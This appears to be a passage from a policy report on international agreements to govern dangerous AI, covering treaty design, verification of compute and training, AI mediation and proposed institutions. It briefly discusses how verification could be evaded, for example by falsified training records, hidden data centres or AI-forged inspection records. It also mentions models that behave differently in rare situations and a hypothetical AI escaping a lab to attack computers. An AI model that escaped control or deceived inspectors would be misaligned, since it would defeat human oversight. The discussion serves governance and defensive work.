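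The Kyoto Protocol was narrow and relatively deep, with legally binding targets for only 37 countries. The 2015 Paris Agreement is broad and shallow. Its 195 signatories chose their own targets, which are not legally binding. Harstad thinks each approach may have suited its time. A broad and shallow agreement works better when many important countries might join but few would do so regardless of the terms. By 2015, several developing economies had become major polluters, and some of the countries that had accepted Kyoto's first targets were unwilling to accept more. But the Paris Agreement does little to stop members from leaving, and the United States left for a second time in January 2026.

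Negotiators sometimes win broad support for an agreement by removing nearly everything that would change behaviour. Downs and colleagues say that Mediterranean countries reached consensus on a plan to protect their sea by leaving out meaningful limits on dumping, and that pollution then increased. Research at Durham University (2023) found that countries are two and a half times as likely to ratify regional environmental agreements as global ones. Having fewer countries involved may help, but regional agreements may also deal with easier problems.

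Barrett's result is less discouraging when only a few countries can create the danger. A stable treaty among three countries would not limit most climate pollution, but it could include every country able to build the most advanced AI, as long as there were only a few.

### Climate clubs

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a way to make an agreement both broad and deep. Members would adopt a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated whether 15 regions would join at four carbon prices and at tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

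| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if every region joins | What tariffs achieve |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Full participation at about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | Full participation at about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the possible gains at 5%, though two regions stay out even at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

If the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries have joined, joining without tariffs would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off. Most of that gain, $36.7 billion, comes from the tariffs it could impose on outsiders. Without this benefit, joining would still be worth $7.4 billion, because it would protect American exporters from the other members' tariffs.

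When Nordhaus simulated Kyoto's original membership without penalties, cooperation collapsed every time. His model of a climate club, which puts tariffs on outsiders, assumes that they don't retaliate. He thinks preventing retaliation would require changes to trade law, and warns that a badly used club could damage the trading system. Using a later model, Bourany (2024) finds that even a club with tariffs has to set a lower carbon tax to attract more countries.

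The club works poorly at $100 because the cost of joining rises with the carbon price, while the cost of being shut out stays the same. This is a serious limitation for technologies with a large prize. In the example above, the tariffs would cost the United States $15.6 billion a year if it stayed out, about 0.1 per cent of its national income at the time. A government that hoped to dominate the world with superintelligence would pay that. Cutting off its supply of advanced chips would be a stronger deterrent.

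### How members change the rules

An agreement on a fast-moving technology needs a procedure for updating its limits, but the fastest procedures often leave the most countries feeling that others have imposed the rules on them.

| Decision rule | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Consensus** | Slow, since any member can block a decision | High, because no country is bound against its will |
| **Weighted majority** | Faster, unless a member with many votes objects | Lower among countries with few votes |
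| **Double majority** | Months, if both groups agree | Fairly high, since neither group can impose its will |
| **Tacit acceptance** | One to two years, with a date set in advance | Fairly high, since members can object |
| **Emergency powers** | Days or weeks | Often low, because few people decide |
| **Expiry date** | Forces a decision by a fixed date | High, because renewal needs fresh consent |

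Adopting a treaty by majority vote does not make the countries that matter most accept it. In 1996, India used the consensus rule at the Conference on Disarmament to block the nuclear test ban treaty. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote, but the treaty still cannot take effect without India's ratification.

The International Monetary Fund gives larger economies more votes. Its most important decisions need 85 per cent of the total, and the United States has about 16 per cent, so it can block them alone. A 2010 agreement to give emerging economies more influence took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it. The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure uses a double majority, which requires a majority in each of two groups of countries. Under this rule, no single country can block a decision if both groups are large enough.

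A series of shipping safety amendments passed between 1966 and 1973 never took effect because too few governments formally accepted them. Regulators responded by adopting tacit acceptance. Under the 1974 safety convention, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of members object, or members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to bring in new port security rules, which they adopted in December 2002 and applied from July 2004. But a country that objects in time is exempt, which would be dangerous if one exempt country could cause a catastrophe.

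The UN Security Council acted much faster after the same attacks, taking 17 days to order every country to make financing terrorism a crime. Each of its five permanent members can veto such an order, so the Council is unlikely to restrain any of them. WHO's director-general can also act quickly, and in July 2022 declared mpox an international emergency although most of the expert committee opposed it. The declaration carried only non-binding recommendations, which may be why governments tolerate one official having this power.

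Expiry dates stop outdated rules from lasting for ever, but they can also leave no rules in place, as happened when New START ended. Harstad identifies a less obvious drawback, which is that governments invest less in clean energy if an agreement will soon expire. A country that has invested can reduce emissions cheaply, so governments expect that negotiators may demand more of it at renewal. A longer agreement reduces this problem but fixes limits that may turn out to be wrong.

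### Why some organisations perform well and others die

Governments usually set up an organisation to run an important agreement. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), the political scientist Ranjit Lall compared the performance of about 50 international organisations, using ratings by donor governments. Organisations tended to perform best when their staff could set priorities and run programmes without constant interference from member states. Formal guarantees of independence mattered much less than independence in practice, which came partly from alliances with charities, companies and other bodies that could resist pressure from governments.

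Lall's explanation is that each government has reasons to divert an organisation to its own ends, even though all would benefit if none did. Donors' ratings are an imperfect measure. Many of the organisations deliver aid or technical help, whereas a body that could inspect military projects or stop the development of a technology would face much stronger pressure from powerful states.

*Death of International Organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) found that more than a third of the international organisations founded since 1815 had ceased to exist by 2015. Wars and economic crises ended many of them, and young organisations and those with few members were especially vulnerable. A new organisation of a few AI powers would have both weaknesses. Other organisations continue to operate but make little progress towards their goals. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classed about 38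 per cent of international economic organisations as "zombies" of this kind.

### Seven features of agreements that work

The evidence suggests that an agreement on a dangerous and valuable technology should have seven features, though the support is much stronger for some than for others.

| Feature | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| **A shared account of the danger** | Laboratory groups cooperated when they knew where the danger began | Moderate, but governments signed the ozone treaty before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic loss |
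| **Participation of every party able to cause the danger** | Any country with smallpox could reinfect the others | Strong as logic, but smaller negotiating groups tend to produce more effective treaties |
| **Credible checking** | Missile inspections worked, while the biological weapons treaty had none and failed to stop a huge Soviet programme | Moderate, since oversight and transparency alone showed no benefit in the pooled studies |
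| **Penalties that cost the punisher little** | Ports detained tankers, and ozone treaty members restricted trade | The best statistical support of the seven, weakened by selection |
| **A share in the gains** | China and India joined the ozone treaty after it offered them money | Moderate for persuading countries to join, weaker for changing what they do |
| **Rules that can change quickly** | Members repeatedly tightened the ozone limits | Strong for speed, with few cases showing better outcomes |
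| **Protection against capture by one power** | Organisations with more independence in practice performed better | Suggestive, and mostly from less sensitive fields |

Checking and penalties depend on each other. Suppose the members in Harstad's model value the next period at 90 per cent of the present one and stop cooperating for good if they catch anyone cheating. They can then sustain the ideal cuts if their chance of catching a cheat is at least 11 per cent in each period. With a 5 per cent chance they can sustain only 62 per cent of those cuts, and with a 1 per cent chance only 17 per cent. This assumes that members survive the breach and can respond.

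Self-reporting is a weak basis for penalties. WHO members assess their own readiness for epidemics every year, but *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (2025) notes that governments can manipulate these reports and that outside evaluations remain voluntary. WHO's code on recruiting health workers from abroad is also voluntary and seems to have had little effect. Four years after its adoption, most people interviewed in four rich countries for *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment of health personnel* reported that it had led to no significant policy changes.

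Full participation conflicts with several of the other features. Strict inspections, penalties and majority votes give governments reasons to stay out, and powerful governments often demand a veto before they will join. Negotiators could limit membership to countries able to cause the danger, but the number of such countries will grow if the technology becomes cheaper. Sharing the gains attracts members, but sharing a dual-use technology can also enable more countries to misuse it.

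Inspections can also make it easier for a powerful country to use an agreement for its own ends. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government, which gave other countries a reason to distrust inspectors. Penalties carry a similar risk, because the countries that can impose them with little harm to themselves have the largest markets or the most important technology, and they can use the same power to block an agreement. In October 2025 the United States threatened tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions against countries that supported a charge on emissions from ships. Members of the International Maritime Organization then voted 57 to 49 to postpone their decision on the charge for a year.

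## How an AI agreement could be checked, and how AI could help states cooperate

An agreement to limit dangerous AI would need checks on at least four things: where the most advanced chips are, what large training runs developers do on them, whether developers test new models properly before release, and whether anyone uses AI for forbidden purposes. Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Training runs are harder to check because they leave few traces outside the data centre. Tests can mislead if a developer knows the questions beforehand, and testing only the products on sale would miss systems that developers keep for their own use.

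Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged how well states could verify different kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | Could states verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
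| Limit what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Limit AI-enabled weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

These are expert judgements, though Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, such as rapid improvements in algorithms and training spread across many small data centres. Weapons get the worst rating because armed forces guard them closely and can change their software after an inspector leaves. At their November 2026 meeting, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor this.

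### Six methods of checking

The next table draws mainly on Harack and colleagues and on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements.

| Method | What it can detect | Secrets it exposes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | New chips that never reach an approved site | Who buys chips and where they are | Feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold |
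| **Data-centre inspection** | Undeclared equipment or activity at known sites | Layout, equipment and anything else inspectors notice | Possible once governments allow access |
| **Satellite and energy monitoring** | Large undeclared sites | Little from satellites, more from electricity records | Works now for large sites |
| **Hardware that reports or limits use** | Forbidden computations on monitored chips | Potentially code and usage, depending on the design | Months for network devices, years for new chips |
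| **Secure review of training records** | False claims about how a developer trained a model | Ideally only the result | Works in demonstrations, but not yet secure enough for rival powers |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Secret projects and false declarations | Anything the person knows | Quick to set up, but unreliable alone |

A registry is practical because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to an approved data centre. Finding chips already sold is harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could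 trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because such sites need distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial buildings. Electricity records are of limited help because factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. There may be as many as 30,000 data centres above a tenth of a megawatt, so a check that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would raise 300 false alarms.

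Hardware checks can sit on the AI chip or elsewhere in the data centre. Some chips already have security features that could help, but adding new ones means redesigning some of the most complex objects people make. A rival would struggle to confirm that a new feature had no hidden purpose, because examining the whole chip would destroy it. Devices attached to the network are simpler, and both sides could build them together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a group of AI chips and the outside world, using equipment that doesn't require either side to trust the other's processors. Inspectors could use the record to detect undeclared work, but they would need another way to tell whether the declared work followed the rules.

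Secure review of training records could provide that. In the version that Harack and colleagues describe, it works in four steps:

1. As a developer trains a model, monitored hardware produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data and software. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but nobody can change the contents later without producing a different code.
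2. The developer takes the original records to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together.
3. Computers there confirm that the records match the codes, then run the agreed checks.
4. Both sides learn whether the developer passed, and neither sees the other's secrets.

The checkers could repeat a random sample of the work in a training run instead of the whole run. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of its records, repeating 60 randomly chosen pieces would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one false record. The chance would fall to 45 per cent if the developer had falsified only 1 per cent.

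*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies more than 20 methods and points out that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part. The methods can also support one another. Inspections of declared sites can miss a secret programme, as they did in Iraq, but an employee might report it.

### How long it would take and what it might cost

Harack and colleagues think designing, building and installing network devices could take as little as several months with a focused effort. New security features on chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to produce enough new chips to replace a meaningful share of the old ones. Checking at scale whether data centres follow the rules would take a few years by either route. These estimates depend on governments wanting to succeed. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International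 Agreements About AI Development*, also assume substantial political will.

The cost of installing the network devices at scale is still an open question, according to Harack and colleagues. Governments currently spend little on testing AI. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main US testing agency at $15 million and its British counterpart's at almost $90 million. By comparison, Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. One per cent of that would be about 350 times the US agency's budget, so access is likely to be a bigger obstacle than money. Lee and Hedlin also note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked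 the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

### Catching a violation in time

Suppose inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret project in any three-month period. If the periods are independent, the inspectors have a 76 per cent chance of finding it within a year (1 − 0.7⁴).

That will deter a government only if discovery comes before the project pays off. Let G be the government's gain if it finishes the project in secret, P the penalty if inspectors find and stop it first, and d the chance that they do. Cheating is a bad bet if

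d × P > (1 − d) × G

The table shows the smallest penalty that would make it one.

| Time the project needs | Chance of discovery before it finishes | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30% | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 51% | 0.96 |
| 1 year | 76% | 0.32 |
| 2 years | 94% | 0.06 |

If a project would give a country a decisive military advantage, other countries may be unable to impose a penalty more than twice as large as the gain. If they discover the project only after it has succeeded, they may be too late to impose any penalty. An agreement that slows dangerous projects therefore also makes them easier to deter, even if inspectors get no better at finding them.

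Assuming that inspections are independent is optimistic. Suppose inspectors have no way to detect half of all secret projects, and have a 60 per cent chance each quarter of finding each of the others. They would still find 30 per cent of projects in the first quarter, but only 49 per cent within a year. Repeating the same inspection doesn't help with projects it can't detect, so inspectors need methods that fail for different reasons.

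### Smaller models and undeclared sites

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared limit the number of calculations in a training run, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The lower the limit, the smaller the site that could break it. The next table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's advertised maximum.

| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
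|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | About 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | About 10 months |

Only a very large site could exceed the highest limit in a reasonable time, and satellites are good at finding such sites. The lowest limit comes from a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A site too small for satellites to find reliably could reach that limit within a month. The draft therefore requires monitoring of any group of chips equivalent to 16 H100s, about 1/600 the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find.

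A high limit is easier to enforce but allows more dangerous training. It also becomes less protective as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to produce a model of the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared sites is the part of verification most likely to fail first. They do not rule out that a government could actively hide a site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also say that their figure for what satellites can find rests on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. A good registry would limit the problem by keeping new chips from reaching hidden sites. The hidden stock would then shrink as old chips failed, although better algorithms could make the remaining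 ones more useful.

Some proposals would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because these methods undermine every limit on computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing training runs for new methods and checking the data developers use. These reviews would cover only monitored chips, and the techniques for proving which data went into a model are not ready.

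### Would China let outsiders see its models?

Chatham House writes that China "cannot accept" checks that give third parties access to its confidential model weights and training processes. This is Chatham House's assessment, not an official Chinese statement. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic's limits on what METR could publish suggest that American companies have similar reasons to object.

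Chip registries, satellites and measurements of electricity use would still be available as checks if a government refused to show a model's weights. Tests of what a model can do are harder to replace, and secure review is the most promising way to run them without handing over the model. But China would need to trust the hardware in the neutral data centre, and much of the best AI hardware is American. The two governments would also have to agree on where to put the centre and what would happen to its contents if one of them left the agreement.

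Researchers from China, the United States and Europe have begun to work on these problems together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (November 2026) discussed three approaches to verification, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Their paper is evidence that some Chinese scholars want workable checks, though scholars can't commit their government to accepting them.

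### AI that monitors and predicts

AI could make some of these checks cheaper, because it can examine far more images and documents than human analysts can. In the study behind the 10-megawatt figure, an automated system searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above that size in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to measure its accuracy, and newer systems may do better. But no system can identify a data centre that looks the same as an office in the images.

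AI forecasting could help governments that disagree about how serious a danger is. In 2024 Halawi and colleagues found that a system built on language models could predict events nearly as well as the combined judgement of people on public forecasting sites. If two governments had both tested such a system on hundreds of past questions, they might trust its warnings more than each other's claims.

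A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is weaker evidence about their forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance, and none of them happens. That would occur 37 per cent of the time if the forecasts were right, but also 13 per cent of the time if the true chance were 2 per cent. In Jones's model, the difference between a 1 and a 2 per cent risk could determine whether to use a dangerous AI at all. Governments may also have no past cases similar enough to an AI takeover to test a forecaster on.

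### The Habermas Machine

Governments that agree about the danger may still need help finding terms they can all accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in Britain. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through free and rational discussion.

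Participants privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system then held a simulated election and showed the winning statement to the group. Participants criticised it, and the system used their criticisms to write a new version.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups from 439 participants and made one member of each group the mediator. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had instructions and a financial incentive but were not professionals.

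Discussion through the system also made groups less divided. In the main trials, the larger side's lead over the smaller grew by about eight percentage points. In one trial, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. The 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. Views also converged in the rounds where participants preferred the human's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI. An online assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, provided some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

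The participants had little reason to lie and did not have to carry out what they endorsed, whereas governments negotiating over AI would have strong reasons to exaggerate. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that a mediator which measures the strength of people's preferences may reward those who overstate them. The Habermas Machine reduces this problem by using rankings instead, but a negotiator could still give a false ranking.

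Maximising agreement may also be the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the objection that this aim could conflict with the freedom to argue, which deliberation is meant to protect. In diplomacy, the aim could also favour shallow agreements.

Later trials have come somewhat closer to real conflicts. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used AI and online discussions from April to July 2024 to write joint statements, including demands to world leaders. Each final statement won at least 84 per cent agreement. That is impressive in the months after 7 October 2023, but these participants were already working for peace.

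Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, asked 164 people to play the seller in an angry dispute over a basketball jersey, with an AI system as the buyer. Talks failed in 47 per cent of cases with an AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with an inexperienced human mediator, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The AI mediator did reduce negative emotion, and it suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. An AI mediator that knew what each government cared about most could look for such trades across many issues at once.

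General AI models still give poor advice on actual conflicts, by the standards of the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which advises on peace processes. IFIT asked six models about cases from Mexico, Sudan and Syria. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports an average score of 37.1 out of 100, up from 26.7 a year earlier. The best model scored 47, below the pass mark of 50.

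### Revealing one fact and nothing else

Parties often refuse to share information because they can't share only the part that matters. Structured transparency means arranging a check so that it reveals an agreed fact and nothing else. A sniffer dog at an airport does this when it signals that a suitcase contains explosives without showing what else is inside. Drexler applied the idea to security and international cooperation in *AI Prospects* in 2024. Secure review of training records is one example.

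The checker may have secrets to protect too. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic that protected both sides' secrets. The participants inspected the same code, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other.

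The demonstration relied on security features in existing chips. Harack thinks these are probably good enough for commercial models but does not count on them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Safeguards strong enough for state secrets will take a few more years of research and engineering.

Even a perfectly secure system can reveal too much if the parties ask it too many questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify any whole number from one to a million, such as the exact number of chips at a military site. An agreement would therefore have to limit the questions the parties can ask as well as the answers they receive.

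### Trusting a rival's AI

AI can also help states deceive each other, for example by producing convincing false records for inspectors. A cryptographic commitment proves that nobody has changed a record since the commitment was made, but not that the record was true. Both sides therefore need to trust the equipment that produces the record.

Better tools for negotiating and forecasting could also help one government outmanoeuvre another. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, 80,000 Hours acknowledges this risk but expects such tools to do more good than harm, partly because truly malicious people seem to be uncommon. That reason is less reassuring about rival governments, which can want an advantage without being malicious. 80,000 Hours also recommends making the tools widely available, but this would help only if weaker countries could use them without relying on a rival for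 access.

How much governments need to trust an AI system depends on what they use it for. They can safely consider a trade-off that a rival's system proposes, because each government can work out for itself what it would gain and lose. They can't so easily check a rival system's conclusion that a secret data centre contains nothing forbidden. Inspecting the system first would help, but researchers can't yet reliably tell from a model's weights whether it will behave differently in rare situations. Each government could instead run its own system on the same evidence inside the neutral data centre, and human inspectors could investigate whenever the two disagreed.

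## Institutions proposed for AI and what governments have agreed so far

Most proposals for an international AI body copy an organisation or treaty that already exists. Five designs have attracted the most detailed work.

| Design | What it would do | Who would decide | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspectorate, like the IAEA** | Check that countries and companies follow agreed safety rules | A board of member states | Members, with richer ones paying more |
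| **Joint laboratory, like CERN** | Research AI safety, or build advanced AI itself | A council with one vote per country | Members, in proportion to national income |
| **Jointly owned project, like Intelsat** | Build advanced AI and sell access to it | Owners, with votes that depend on their shares | Owners, who also divide the profits |
| **Framework convention** | Set common goals, then add detailed protocols | A conference of all members | Members, who at first need only a small secretariat |
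| **Treaty halting superintelligence** | Ban large training runs and the most dangerous research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Members pay for checks, and AI companies lose future products |

### Inspecting the most powerful countries

Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a certain level of ability or computing power. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea three weeks later. Such an agency need not cost much. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, about as much as a levy of 0.1 per cent on the largest cloud companies' estimated investment in 2026 would raise.

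The NPT lets the five nuclear-weapon states keep inspectors out, but an AI agency would have to inspect the strongest countries first, because their companies build the most advanced systems. If the agency caught the United States or China breaking the rules, that country could veto any punishment by the UN Security Council.

In 2023, Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a way round the veto. Each government would license its own developers, and the international body would check only whether the government enforced common standards. Members would refuse to buy AI products from countries that failed this check, or to sell them AI chips. The United States already does something similar in aviation. If a country's regulator falls below international standards, that country's airlines can't start new routes to the United States. The AI trade restrictions would put real pressure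 on a medium-sized country that wanted chips, but less on the United States, which controls much of the chip supply, or on China, which has a huge home market and is building its own chip industry.

### A laboratory for safety, or for everything

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. Its convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in 2017. Later proposals are for either a modest version or an ambitious one.

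The modest version of a joint laboratory would do only safety research, with computing power that no university can afford. Lewis Ho and colleagues, who compared several possible institutions in 2023, warned that such a laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. Companies might also refuse to let it study their best models, which supporters would address by negotiating access in advance. The design's main attraction, as with shared telescopes, is that no country has to give anything up to join, but for the same reason it would do nothing to stop a race.

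In the ambitious version, the laboratory would build the most advanced AI and everyone else would have to stop. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed this in 2023 as the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would end the race by creating a monopoly, which is what its critics fear. Supporters reply that a race would also end in a monopoly if the prize is as large as the racers think, and that an international monopoly would at least answer to more than one government. The laboratory would also have to abandon CERN's rule on publishing, since publishing a dangerous model would make it available to everyone.

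### Shares in a common project

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that Intelsat is a better model than CERN, because most uses of AGI would be commercial. The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964 to build a worldwide satellite network for telephone calls and television. An American company, Comsat, initially owned about 61 per cent of it. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, a member's share depended on how much it used the network, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Important decisions normally needed two thirds of the votes, so the United States could still block them unless nearly all the other members united against it.

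The bargain worked because Western Europe could not launch its own communications satellites, while the United States needed foreign customers and ground stations abroad to connect calls. An American-led AI project could likewise offer chips and models in return for money, electricity and specialised equipment, such as the Dutch machines that print circuits onto chips.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik did no harm, but a second superintelligence project could cause the catastrophe that the first was meant to avoid. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that joint ownership would still be better for the United States and its allies than an American project alone. That seems right, since allies with shares would have less reason to build their own systems, but the race with China would remain. China joined Intelsat in 1977,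 thirteen years after it began, but there may not be time to wait that long with AI.

### Starting with a framework

Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges in 2024. Governments would first agree on broad aims: sharing the benefits, reducing the worst risks and making legitimate decisions about humanity's future. Protocols would add the details. A few countries could agree on a security protocol while the rest were still negotiating about benefits.

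A framework convention gives willing governments a place to negotiate, but it can't make the others willing, and they can sign it without changing anything. Global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since countries signed the climate convention in 1992. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, deals with human rights and democracy and doesn't oblige members to apply it to national security. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did lead to the Montreal Protocol within 30 months, but the United States already wanted limits.

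### Stopping altogether

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the strictest proposal. It would limit training runs and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made compliance harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as much computation as the draft allows, so the treaty would end frontier model training as companies now do it.

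Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist. The treaty would require the most from the two countries that expect to gain the most from AI, and if Bostrom's figures are anywhere near right, a long halt could also lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. MIRI responds that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, so there is no safe version for an inspectorate to certify or a joint project to build. The choice between these designs depends more on whether that is true than on voting rules. A ready draft also has some value even if no government wants it today, because governments can act quickly after a disaster, as they did when they wrote the convention on reporting nuclear accidents within months of Chernobyl.

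### Who would control a central body?

The five designs differ greatly in how much they risk concentrating power. Inspectors would learn secrets but own no AI. A framework convention would have almost no power to abuse. A laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced AI could have more power than any organisation in history, and a halt would put its two leading members in charge of enforcing it on every other country.

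One protection against misuse of the most advanced model is to divide control of it. Suppose five governments each hold a key, and any three keys are enough to use the model. If each government has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling into the hands of someone who would misuse it, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9 per cent. Requiring all five keys would lower this to one in 100,000, but would let any one government block a use that the others needed.

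Keys offer little protection if one country hosts the computers, because its soldiers could seize the model's files. Spreading the computers around the world, as the 1946 plan proposed for atomic plants, wouldn't help, because a thief needs only one copy of the model. A central project therefore needs security that even its host can't break, and none exists yet.

### The United Nations panel and the Geneva dialogue

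No government has adopted any of the five designs. The United Nations has taken the smaller step of creating a scientific panel and an annual discussion, both limited to non-military AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, arguing that the UN was exceeding its mandate.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The panel also warns that clear evidence may come too late for governments to use. The report covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to its effects on work, security, human rights and children.

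Governments were due to discuss it in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly had already decided that the meeting would produce a summary by its chairs instead of a negotiated text, so governments could not have agreed on limits there. The panel's next report will inform the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

Chatham House adds that the UN is cutting its spending and usually works by consensus, which tends to weaken a text to what the least willing member will accept. A panel with members from every region could still be useful later, because rival governments are more likely to believe an estimate that their own scientists helped make. Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment cooperated when they knew where the danger began.

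### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The most important talks have been between the United States and China. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (or "SI", its term for AI in general) and a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the Chinese government confirmed the channel in a one-page statement. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

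On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". For example, if an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, China might think the US had attacked deliberately. A quick and honest warning could prevent retaliation.

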